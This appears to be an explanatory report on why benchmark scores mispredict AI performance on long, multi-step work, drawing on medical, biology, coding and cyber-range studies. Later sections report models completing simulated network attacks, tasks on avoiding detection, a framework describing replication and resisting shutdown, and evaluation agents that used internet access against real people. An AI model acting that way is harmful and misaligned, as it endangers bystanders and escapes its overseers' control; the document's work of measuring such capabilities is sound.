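A model's horizon may lengthen because the model makes fewer errors at each step, recovers from more of them, or handles long contexts better, and a longer horizon isn't enough to tell which. Fewer errors at each step could explain the growth on their own, so horizons can lengthen quickly while models still perform worse inside larger tasks than on isolated questions.

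### A diagnostic workflow in which AI beat physicians

People also lose accuracy when a job has many steps, and AI systems sometimes lose less. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents ask questions, order tests and debate possible diagnoses. In simulated versions of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with access to reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

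The hard set contained 304 cases, and physicians without reference materials correctly diagnosed 22% of the cases they were given, the Korean journalist 박 reports in *의사보다 낫네* (2026). The Chinese news site IT之家 notes in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) that the specialists who normally treat such patients did not take part. It adds that much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models, and that the harness improved their results further.

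The result shows that models don't always fall behind people once a task has many steps. But it does not measure how much accuracy the system loses by having to gather the evidence itself, which would require comparing its diagnoses with those it makes when it receives all the findings at once. The system could lose a good deal of accuracy and still beat physicians, who also have to gather the evidence.

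The evidence also comes only from simulations. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish any effect on patients and that a hospital study is planned. In a simulated case, the answers to the system's questions come from a medical record, whereas a worried person at home may not know which symptoms to mention.

### Medical advice for the public

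Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when members of the public consult a model. Their randomised trial, in *Nature Medicine*, had 1,298 participants in the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing a person with symptoms. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose the right level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

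The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models, all from 2024.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

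Participants with a model did no better than the control group on either question. They did worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were about 1.76 times as high.

The models could nearly always name a relevant condition from a complete description, so most of the participants' failures to name one arose in their exchanges with the models. But the models failed on the level of care 44% of the time even when they worked alone. Better communication could have brought participants up to the models' level, but many of their answers about the level of care would still have been wrong.

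The transcripts show roughly where information was lost with GPT-4o. The model named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it received the full scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition. The rate therefore fell by about 29 percentage points before the model gave its advice, and by at least 31 more between the advice and the final answer.

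Part of the earlier loss came from incomplete descriptions. In 16 of the 30 conversations Bean and colleagues examined, the participant's first message left out important information. One participant whose scenario described gallstones mentioned severe stomach pain after a takeaway meal but not where the pain was. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant accepted that.

The participant is only partly to blame for this, since a doctor would have asked where it hurt. A model that patients consult needs to ask such questions too, but a test that supplies the full scenario never requires it to. The model may have learned the signs of gallstones and still fail to ask about the one it needs, much as an agent may fail to sort tools when nobody has told it to.

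The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The model caused this failure, since both users had given it nearly the same information.

The later loss has more to do with how people use advice. The models suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, and only about a third of the suggestions were correct. A participant without medical training could not easily choose between them. Replies that ranked the possibilities and explained how to tell them apart might have helped, so the model's behaviour could have affected this loss too.

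Simulated users were a poor substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues had another language model play the patient, 60.7% of final answers included a relevant condition, far more than with human participants. Simulated colleagues in office benchmarks may also be unrealistically helpful.

The trial does not establish how large the gap between a model's knowledge and its users' answers is in late 2026, because newer models may ask better questions. More experienced users could also shrink the gap. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating any single trial as evidence about a particular combination of model, task and users.

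### Novices in a biology laboratory

Some tasks require physical skill as well as good advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use the internet and the leading language models of the time, and the other could use only the internet.

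| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% (53 of 77) | 55.3% (42 of 76) |

Models of that period did very well on written questions about laboratory work. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical virology problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. Someone who knew only these scores might have expected the models to help novices a great deal.

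The trial found no significant difference in completing the workflow, but it could not have detected a moderate one. With so few successes, the data are compatible with a drop of about 9 percentage points or a rise of about 6, and a 6-point rise would have nearly doubled the completion rate. Workflow completion is also an insensitive measure because errors accumulate across tasks. If the workflow requires three independent tasks and help raises the success rate on each from 40% to 45%, the completion rate rises only from 6% to 9%.

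Results on the separate tasks were more favourable to the models. Participants with access to them had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in cell culture (p = 0.059), well above the 0.005 threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new causal claims.

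Hong and colleagues combined the results across tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than no benefit, but the trial does not rule out a small harm.

The written test and the laboratory trial measure different things, so their results are not directly comparable. A virology question tests whether a model can identify a fault from a description. In the laboratory, a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately, understand the model's reply and carry it out by hand. Any of these steps can fail even if the model's knowledge is perfect. The model may also give worse advice than its test score suggests, because it has to work from the novice's description.

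The success rates don't distinguish between these possibilities, which limits what the trial implies for assessments of dangerous capabilities. Experts could read the conversations and judge whether the advice was right for what the novice had described and for what had actually happened. If it was right only for the description, the conversation didn't establish what had happened. If it was right in both respects and the novice still failed, the novice probably misunderstood the advice or lacked the manual skill to follow it.

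## Studies of what test scores measure, and why they miss these failures

Models' high scores on written virology questions poorly predicted how much the models would help novices in the laboratory. Psychologists have worked on this kind of problem since the 1950s, because they also use short tests to judge what people can do in other settings.

### Three kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its name implies or its designers claim. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it mainly tests whether models can fix simple bugs in a few well-known projects, which is a narrower ability than skill in software engineering.

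Ecological validity is how closely the conditions of a test resemble the conditions of use. When researchers gave models a doctor's complete description of a patient, the test had low ecological validity for medical advice to the public, because real users leave out important symptoms.

Predictive validity is how well scores predict later results that someone cares about. A shop owner could test two models on sorting goods and then check whether the one with the higher score also fills more orders correctly over the next month.

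A test can have one kind of validity without the others. A simulated workday resembles real work, but an agent that fails it may lack any of a dozen skills, and the failure alone doesn't show which. A test can also predict performance for an irrelevant reason. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so a spelling test might predict how well models handle office work that involves no spelling.

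### Checking validity with statistics and theory

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tried to separate ability from model size. Suppose large models score 90% in both arithmetic and history, and small models score 50% in both. The scores are perfectly correlated, but this is no evidence that arithmetic and history require the same ability. A better check is whether, among models of the same size, those that are better at arithmetic are also better at history.

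Social scientists usually look for hidden abilities by finding groups of scores that rise and fall together. Kearns applied this method to results from a public leaderboard, and the main "ability" it found seemed to reflect little more than model size. Computer scientists instead predict scores from scaling trends, but their method doesn't account for errors in the tests. Kearns combined the two methods in a model where size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some random error. This model fitted the results better than the first method and predicted scores on held-out tests more accurately than the second.

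A researcher could use the same approach to study embedded failures by including two scores for each skill, one from an isolated probe and one from a larger task, and checking whether the two scores still correlate after accounting for size. Kearns used only short tasks, so the thesis does not test this.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that researchers should begin with theory. A nomological network describes how an ability relates to other abilities and to observable tasks. In one widely used theory of human abilities, reasoning includes continuing number sequences, solving logical syllogisms and planning several steps ahead, and people who reason well also tend to have good working memory. A benchmark of only number sequences would cover too little of this network to be called a reasoning benchmark.

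Freiesleben prefers this approach to two others. One is to require that the ability exists inside the model and causes its scores, which researchers cannot yet show for anything as broad as reasoning. The other is to check whether there is enough evidence for each use of a score, but this gives little guidance on what the ability is.

A network also yields predictions that can fail. If "can sort tools" means what a buyer would assume, a model that sorts well when asked should also sort well while ordering a cabinet. If it repeatedly does not, the test measures something narrower than its name suggests. This check works only if the network includes the larger task. Freiesleben also accepts that a network based on research on people may not fit language models.

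*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) uses the term "context blindness" for benchmarks that never vary the context and so cannot show whether an ability depends on it. It proposes asking, before building a test, whether a system without the ability could still pass. The argument is conceptual, and the paper illustrates it by analyzing one research proposal but reports no experiment.

### Do long-context scores predict agent performance?

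Agents need to handle long contexts, so a test of long-context ability might predict how well they work. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) checked this with ten models in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*. They compared the models' scores on three static benchmarks with their results on agent tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. In the static benchmarks, a model receives a long text all at once and gives a single answer.

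| Model | Average on static long-context tests | Average on agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8 | 32.4 |
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.4 | 30.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.6 | 30.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.3 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.8 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.8 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 35.8 | 32.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.2 | 26.1 |

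Li and colleagues report consistently weak correlations between static test scores and agent performance, especially for coding and tool use. The exception was a moderate correlation between scores on the agents' reasoning tasks and on MRCR, a test of keeping track of repeated references in a long text. MRCR was also the static test most similar to those tasks, which required models to find facts in long documents and calculate with them, without any tools.

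Ten models are too few to establish how strong the relationship is. The averages in the table have an ordinary correlation of 0.46, with a 95% range of about −0.24 to 0.84, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a strong one. Removing GPT-5 lowers the correlation to 0.21, while removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best static average but a middling agent average, raises it to 0.70. All ten were leading models of their time, and a correlation is usually weaker within such a narrow group than across models of all levels.

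Li and colleagues' method adds another uncertainty, because they describe correlating the absolute differences between pairs of models instead of the scores themselves. If they ignored which model in each pair was better, the result could be badly misleading. For example, three models could score 30, 50 and 80 on a static test and 80, 60 and 30 on agent tasks. The ranking is reversed, but the differences between pairs are 20, 30 and 50 in both cases, so they would be perfectly correlated.

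The study is a good reason not to assume that a long-context score predicts performance on agent work. It does not show that the two are unrelated, and all ten models it tested date from 2025.

### Design choices that hide failures

Benchmarks often remove the conditions in which failures specific to larger tasks occur, usually for good reasons, such as making results repeatable or scoring cheap.

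Starting every task afresh removes the agent's earlier mistakes, so what a benchmark can detect depends on which parts it resets. Peng and colleagues describe SWE-Chain, which has 155 successive software upgrades. The agent's code carries over from one upgrade to the next, but the conversation starts again, so the benchmark can detect harm from inherited code but not from a context full of old errors. Checking only the requested result can also hide damage. For example, an agent might order the right cabinet but also delete a row of the inventory. AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated apps, detects such side effects by checking the state of the apps afterwards.

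The tools a benchmark supplies can also reveal which skill a question requires, even if the question doesn't mention it. Most agent benchmarks supply only the tools that suit their tasks, so an agent with only a web browser can tell that it is supposed to search. Li and colleagues removed this cue by giving agents the tools for every kind of task at once. Average scores fell by 7% to 31% relative to their previous levels, with the smallest drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

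Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on a set of customer service tasks fell from 50% to 38% when it also had tools meant for other kinds of work, and about 40% of its tool calls went to those extra tools. The extra tools also made the context longer, but the length of the tool descriptions probably explains little of the drop. When Li and colleagues cut the descriptions from 42,000 tokens to 24,000, the model's score on tool-use tasks hardly changed.

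An agent can get a high average score on the parts of its jobs without finishing a single job. Suppose two agents each attempt ten jobs, and each job has ten parts, the last of which is fitting the other nine together. The first agent gets the first nine parts right in every job but always fails the last one. The second completes nine jobs perfectly and gets every part of the other job wrong. Both score 90%, but the first agent has finished no jobs and the second has finished nine.

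Partial credit has the same drawback. NL2Repo-Bench asks agents to write 104 complete software projects. Peng and colleagues report that the best agent passed 40.2% of the tests on average, but no agent fully completed more than five projects. Partial credit helps researchers distinguish an agent that nearly finished from one that made no progress, but a user who needs a working program also has to know the completion rate.

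Pass@k hides unreliability, and it can make a composition gap appear where there is none, as the example with two 30% steps showed. It also reflects what a user would get only if someone can pick out the successful attempt. On coding tasks, Qwen3-235B succeeded 22% of the time with one attempt, and at least one of four attempts succeeded 40% of the time. When Li and colleagues had the model compare its own four attempts in pairs and choose the best, its choice was right only 30% of the time. A user without an answer key would get closer to 30% than to 40%.

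### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

A benchmark scored automatically can measure only what software can check. Programming benchmarks usually run tests from the original project. The project's maintainers also care whether a patch (a proposed code change) is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features intact.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to be merged into its project.

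Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, so the result is weak evidence about test-passing patches in general. Even if half of such patches were good enough, there would be a 6% chance of finding none among four. The faults in the four are more informative. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not implement the main feature correctly despite passing the tests. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each patch, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the maintainers had spent on the original tasks.

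A larger review, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Since the models had not been told to write tests, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

Maintainers disagree with one another and change their minds, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if a model passes the automatic tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would merge its patches on 25%, the adjustment raises the 25% to 37% and narrows the gap from 35 percentage points to 23.

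Across the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and the raw rate was about 35 points below. METR concludes that, even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some rejected patches had only stylistic faults, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch from a model as one from a person. It may be slightly unfair to the models, because maintainers could have recognised some of the old human patches. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a new patch.

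METR found weak signs that acceptance rates were improving more slowly than test scores, by about 10 points a year. That difference largely disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best available when released. The newest model reviewed was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap for the leading models of late 2026 is unknown.

The review is good evidence that test scores overstated how much finished work these models produced, but weaker evidence about their skills. METR did not separately ask the models whether they knew a project's conventions, and it expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. A human developer would have received the maintainer's comments and tried again, but the models had only one attempt.

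### Graders that reject good work

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests attached to a human patch check for that particular change, so they can reject other valid solutions. If the human developer named a new function `load_file` and the tests call it by that name, an agent that named it `read_file` will fail, even if the request didn't mention the name.

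An audit that Peng and colleagues cite indicates how much the source of the tests matters. An AI judge disagreed with checks people wrote for the benchmark in 1.4% of cases, and with tests inherited from human patches in 32.4%. Some of these disagreements may be the judge's errors, and the tests may be too lenient in some cases and too strict in others.

How often maintainers would accept a patch that failed the tests varies between benchmarks. In a small sample of such patches from SWE-bench Verified, METR's maintainers would have accepted one for only 1 of 27 issues. People had already screened that benchmark for unfair tests, although OpenAI reports still finding some.

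Faulty graders can make it look as if an agent has an embedded failure when it doesn't. Suppose an agent completes 60% of whole jobs, the rate its results on the separate stages predict. If the checks for the stages are accurate but the tests for the whole job reject 30% of valid solutions, the agent will appear to complete only 42%. The horizon residual would be 0.36, even though the longer job did not impair the agent.

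Overly strict stage checks can instead hide a real failure. If each of four stage checks wrongly rejects 10% of good work, the product baseline will be 34% too low, because the errors multiply. A single final test with the same error rate lowers the observed success rate by only 10%. The agent could then lose more than a quarter of its expected successes in the full job without producing a positive residual.

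### Probes that underestimate a model

A short test can make a model look weaker than it is in real work. In the experiment where agents received the tools for every kind of task, some models got better at searching. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 16% to 23% on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, and from 45% to 57% on another set of web tasks. Li and colleagues describe an agent that had only a web search tool and needed six queries to find a suitable AI model, about which it learned little. With the full set of tools, it searched a catalogue of AI models directly and got the details it needed.

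Feedback also matters, because a programmer who sees an error message can correct a mistake that would have counted as a failure in a one-shot question. In earlier experiments, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini likewise wrote secure functions far more often when it could use files and a command line.

The effect of more time is less predictable. Li and colleagues made agents continue until their context reached a chosen length, even when they would have stopped sooner. Qwen3-235B solved 5% of search tasks at 64,000 tokens and 20% at 112,000, so stopping at 64,000 would have hidden most of its ability. But on tool-use tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 49% at 64,000 tokens to 30% at 128,000. The agents often lost correct answers they had reached earlier. No single limit is fair to every model and task. A tester who compares a probe with a longer job also needs to rule out the tools and the time allowed as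 causes of the difference.

### What does passing a published probe prove?

Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (April 2025) lists simple tasks that leading models failed. Sotala argued that these failures revealed a general weakness, and that later success on the same tasks would not be evidence that the weakness had gone.

One task was a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares, which takes at least 15 moves to solve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves, and pieces disappeared from its diagrams, although it had "double-checked" its solution several times. But when Sotala first asked how to solve such puzzles in general, Claude recommended a suitable search algorithm. When Sotala then gave it the same puzzle, it wrote a program and found the 15-move solution. In another case, Claude was helping to write a story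 where a character left her jacket in a closet with an item in its pocket. Later in the scene, Claude had her touch the item in her pocket.

Sotala argued that developers could easily train a model to do each of these things, but found it worrying that so much other training had not already taught models to do them. If models apply familiar patterns without noticing when a situation is different, training on a published list of failures will fix those failures and leave many others.

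The argument about evidence is partly right, but "no evidence" is too strong unless developers were nearly certain to train on the puzzle. A test result supports a claim only if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If developers were certain to train on the puzzle, a model would pass whether or not it could reason well about new problems, so a pass would be no evidence that it could. If the chance of such training were only 50%, a model with the general ability would be twice as likely to pass as one without it. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the model had the ability should then raise that estimate to 33% after a pass.

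Some of the first replies reported successes that could not have come from training on the list. One reader gave the puzzle to OpenAI's o1, first released in preview in September 2024, and o1 solved it by writing and running a search program. After discussing how longer reasoning might help models check their own work, Sotala became less confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture, lowering the probability from about 70% to at most 30%.

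Another reader replied that such failures may come from unreliability rather than a basic inability to generalise. On this view, a model loses track of a puzzle for much the same reason it loses track of a long sum, and its error rate will fall as models and tools improve. The reader noted that people had often cited a task as proof of a permanent limit, and that the next models did it a few months later. Sotala answered that this pattern fits both views, because each new model may also bring new puzzling failures.

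The rapid growth in METR's time horizons since then favours the second view. Training on a published list of small puzzles could not explain it, particularly since METR added new and harder tasks. Sotala had also expected progress to be concentrated on problems whose answers software can check. METR's results only partly support this, because models also improved on hard-to-score tasks.

Models still fail in surprising ways. Claude Opus 5 could repair most of a set of software defects when given a description of them, but it avoided few of them unprompted. Human reviewers had missed them too. *AI Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a July 2026 conversation in which a paid version of ChatGPT made mistakes about the elementary argument that if either A or B is true, and A is false, then B is true. One conversation cannot show how common such mistakes are.

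The evidence since 2025 therefore counts against the idea that models had reached a limit, but it supports Sotala's advice about old probes. Testers can check whether a model has become more reliable in general or has only learned the listed tasks by writing new versions of each probe and keeping them private. A model that has only learned the listed tasks will do much worse on the new versions, while one that has become more reliable will do about as well on them as on the old ones.

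### A test that could detect the gap

Peng and colleagues propose a procedure for software tasks that would avoid most of these problems. For the four-stage database change, which begins with the layout, the testers would publish the stages before running anything, along with how they will check each one, which stages depend on others, and what the agent may do after a mistake. Otherwise they could try several ways of dividing the job and report the one with the most striking result.

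They then prepare a checkpoint for each stage and record what the agent will find there, including the state of the code, the earlier conversation and any hints about what comes next. Alternative solutions need special care because an agent may choose a good layout that differs from the reference solution. If the next checkpoint assumes the reference layout, it will test the agent in a situation that would never have arisen in its own work.

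Tests of the separate stages and the full job need comparable budgets. In the four-repair example, allowing a second attempt after every error raised the chance of completing all the repairs from 41% to 85%. If only the separate tests allow second attempts, the residual will be 0.73, entirely because of those attempts. Peng and colleagues recommend one comparison with equal budgets for each stage and another with equal total budgets.

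Testers should calculate the prediction before they see the results of the full job. They should also run the job in two versions, one that lists the stages and one that states only the goal. The difference in results would help show how much success depends on the agent working out for itself what needs doing.

If the agent does worse than predicted, the next step is to change one suspected cause at a time rather than compare runs that happened to differ. In SWE-Marathon, for example, none of the 71 runs in which the software shortened the agent's context succeeded, while 8.9% of the other runs did. The difference is too large to be chance, but the shortening may not have caused the failures, because runs that are already going badly tend to last longer and fill up their context. To find out, testers would have to shorten the context in some runs and leave it alone in otherwise identical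 ones.

They should also repeat the analysis with the job divided in several reasonable ways. Suppose an agent completes all four repairs in a job 45% of the time. When tested on one repair at a time, it completes each 80% of the time, which predicts 41% for the whole job and gives a residual of −0.09. When tested on two repairs at a time, it can go back and correct the first while working on the second, and it completes each pair 70% of the time. This predicts 49% and gives a residual of +0.09. Peng and colleagues would draw no conclusion about a gap, because the sign of the residual depends on how the job is divided.

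They suggest separating the effects of length and difficulty by building sets of tasks that differ in only one respect. One set might contain four independent repairs and another a chain of four dependent changes, with all the stages equally hard for the agent when attempted alone. A larger shortfall on the chain would then suggest that the dependence between stages was responsible.

None of the studies that Peng and colleagues reviewed carried out the whole procedure, and the reviewers have not yet done so themselves. One obstacle is the number of runs it requires. If a job has four stages that each succeed 80% of the time, the full job is expected to succeed 41% of the time. A hundred runs of each stage and a hundred of the full job would probably be enough to detect a fall from 41% to 25%. With 25 runs of each, a fall of that size could easily be chance. Each further division of the job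 and each suspected cause requires more runs, some of which may last for hours.

The procedure also needs jobs that testers can stop, copy and restart from an exact state, which is practical for code but much harder for a negotiation or a laboratory experiment. It also works poorly for jobs at the limit of an agent's ability. If the agent's success rates on the separate stages imply that it will complete 1% of jobs, and it completes none in a hundred, error accumulation alone would often produce that result.

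## Consequences for tests of dangerous capabilities and for deployment

Developers and governments cannot wait for a full matched comparison before deciding whether a model is safe to release, and neither can employers who want to use it soon. They usually have scores on parts of the job, and sometimes results from a few simulations of the whole job.

A model that passes a test of every part of a job may still be unable to do the job. Suppose a job has five necessary steps, and a model passes a test of each one 98% of the time. If it did equally well during the job, it would complete at least 90% of jobs, because errors at each step would spoil at most 2% of them. This minimum holds only if the tests cover every step, including noticing that a step is needed, and if no step is harder in the middle of the job than in its test. The experiments with code and conversations found many cases where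 one of these conditions failed.

A model's failure at one part of a task shows that it can't do the whole task only if that part can't be avoided. A burglar who can't pick locks may still get in through an open window. The test must also have given the model the tools, time and help it would have in practice. Otherwise, the model may have failed only because it lacked them.

Component tests can therefore overstate both how dangerous a model is and how far users can rely on it. A low success rate on the whole job can still leave a model dangerous, because an attacker may be able to retry. An employer has little use for a model that completes a job in 30% of attempts, but an attacker who can try ten times unnoticed would succeed at least once 97% of the time, if the attempts are independent.

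### Isolated challenges and simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, uses both kinds of test for cyberattacks. In its isolated challenges, a model must find a weakness in a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, the model must carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps, and another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system and has seven.

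In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges. AISI notes that even these challenges "only test specific skills in isolation". The model was also the first to complete The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

The difference between 73% and 30% does not measure a composition gap, because the range's steps and the challenges were not equally hard. If the model had succeeded at each step 73% of the time, with independent errors, it would have completed all 32 steps about once in 24,000 attempts. Its actual completion rate of 30% implies about 96% success per step, so most steps must have been much easier than the expert challenges.

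Counting completed steps can also mislead. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of earlier models on the same ranges, describes a run that completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps account for only about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole range. The human times are rough too, since AISI's April estimate for the same range was 20 hours.

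The April version of Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower. AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems. A failed run mainly provides evidence about the obstacle that stopped the model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

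The two kinds of test can also rank models differently. On expert challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, or 3 of 10 in AISI's later account. With so few attempts, the reversal could be due to chance.

Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, gave two OpenAI models both isolated tasks and multi-stage scenarios. The table shows the average success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

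| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Someone who saw only the isolated scores would have expected a modest improvement, but the success rate on the scenarios more than doubled. Error accumulation could explain this, since raising accuracy per step from 88% to 95% raises the success rate on ten-step tasks from 28% to 60%. Isolated tests are therefore least informative when a model's ability to carry out whole attacks is growing fastest.

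GPT-6 Astra still failed about half of the isolated tasks that tested avoiding detection, yet it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. Either the scenarios rarely required that skill at the same level, or the model found ways to succeed without it. Irregular did not match the isolated tasks to the stages of the scenarios, so the results don't show which explanation is correct.

### A network with no planned route

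Testers can test the individual steps of a route only if they have thought of that route. In AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, the designers added stronger defences and deliberately planted no route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models reached the goal in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A list of component skills drawn up in advance might have left out some that the two successful models used.

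A configuration error in AISI's cyber range let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). A model that could not break into the outer systems could have skipped that stage.

The result has other limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the goal was narrow, and the network had automated protection but no human defenders. It was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most company networks. But AISI thinks better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results, Zorz reports. In April, it was still reasonable to say that models had many of the skills for an attack but seldom completed one. By December, this was no longer true of the best models in simulated networks, even fairly well-defended ones.

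Autonomous replication is harder to test as a whole, and AISI's RepliBench tests its components separately. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the full ability as surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown and acquiring the resources to keep operating and grow, along with illegal activities that together cause severe harm. A model that passed every component test might still be unable to keep such an operation going for months or notice when part of it had failed. A person could also supply the money, so failing a test of earning it would not rule out replication.

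Realistic tests of whole attacks also carry risks. During a cyber evaluation, AISI gave agents internet access to match an attacker's tools, and in a few runs the agents used it against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. These controls make another incident less likely, but they may also make a test less like a real attack, and a model could then fail because it lacks a tool that an attacker would have.

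### How official reports and developers combine the evidence

Summaries of the International AI Safety Report 2026 differ in how strongly they state its finding about the evaluation gap. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, evaluations before deployment do not always predict real-world behaviour. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* says they "often" fail to anticipate real performance. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* adds that models are less reliable on projects with many steps.

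Developers' safety frameworks usually begin with quick tests and add slower assessments where the quick tests raise concern. OpenAI's framework requires automated tests with preset thresholds for every model it covers. OpenAI can follow these tests with "deep dives", such as trials by experts or laboratory studies. If a model scores below the thresholds, OpenAI's internal safety group may clear it with no further action.

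That shortcut is safe only if a model that fails the quick tests cannot do the dangerous task. OpenAI tries to ensure this by testing with the strongest settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It also treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. These precautions help, but a short test can still miss an ability, as happened with GPT-5.2 on some puzzle moves.

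For cyberattacks, OpenAI avoids part of the problem by not requiring evidence that a model can carry out every step of an attack. A model reaches the highest level, Critical, if it can either carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, or find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed Astra at this level mainly on evidence of the second ability. Accepting such evidence is a sensible precaution, because a skilled attacker could carry out the steps that the model cannot.

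The choice of target also affects how capable a model appears. In tests led by OpenAI's experts, Astra broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular, by contrast, concluded that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

The risk in biology has been harder to judge. Anthropic (2026) writes that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. The 2025 trial with novices left similar uncertainty.

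Passing the quick tests eventually becomes weak evidence that a model is dangerous, because more models that aren't dangerous pass too. Suppose 10 of 100 models could help a novice through a dangerous procedure, and all 10 pass. If 20 of the other 90 also pass, a third of the models that pass are dangerous. If later versions of all 90 pass without becoming more dangerous, the share falls to a tenth, the same as a tester would have guessed before any testing.

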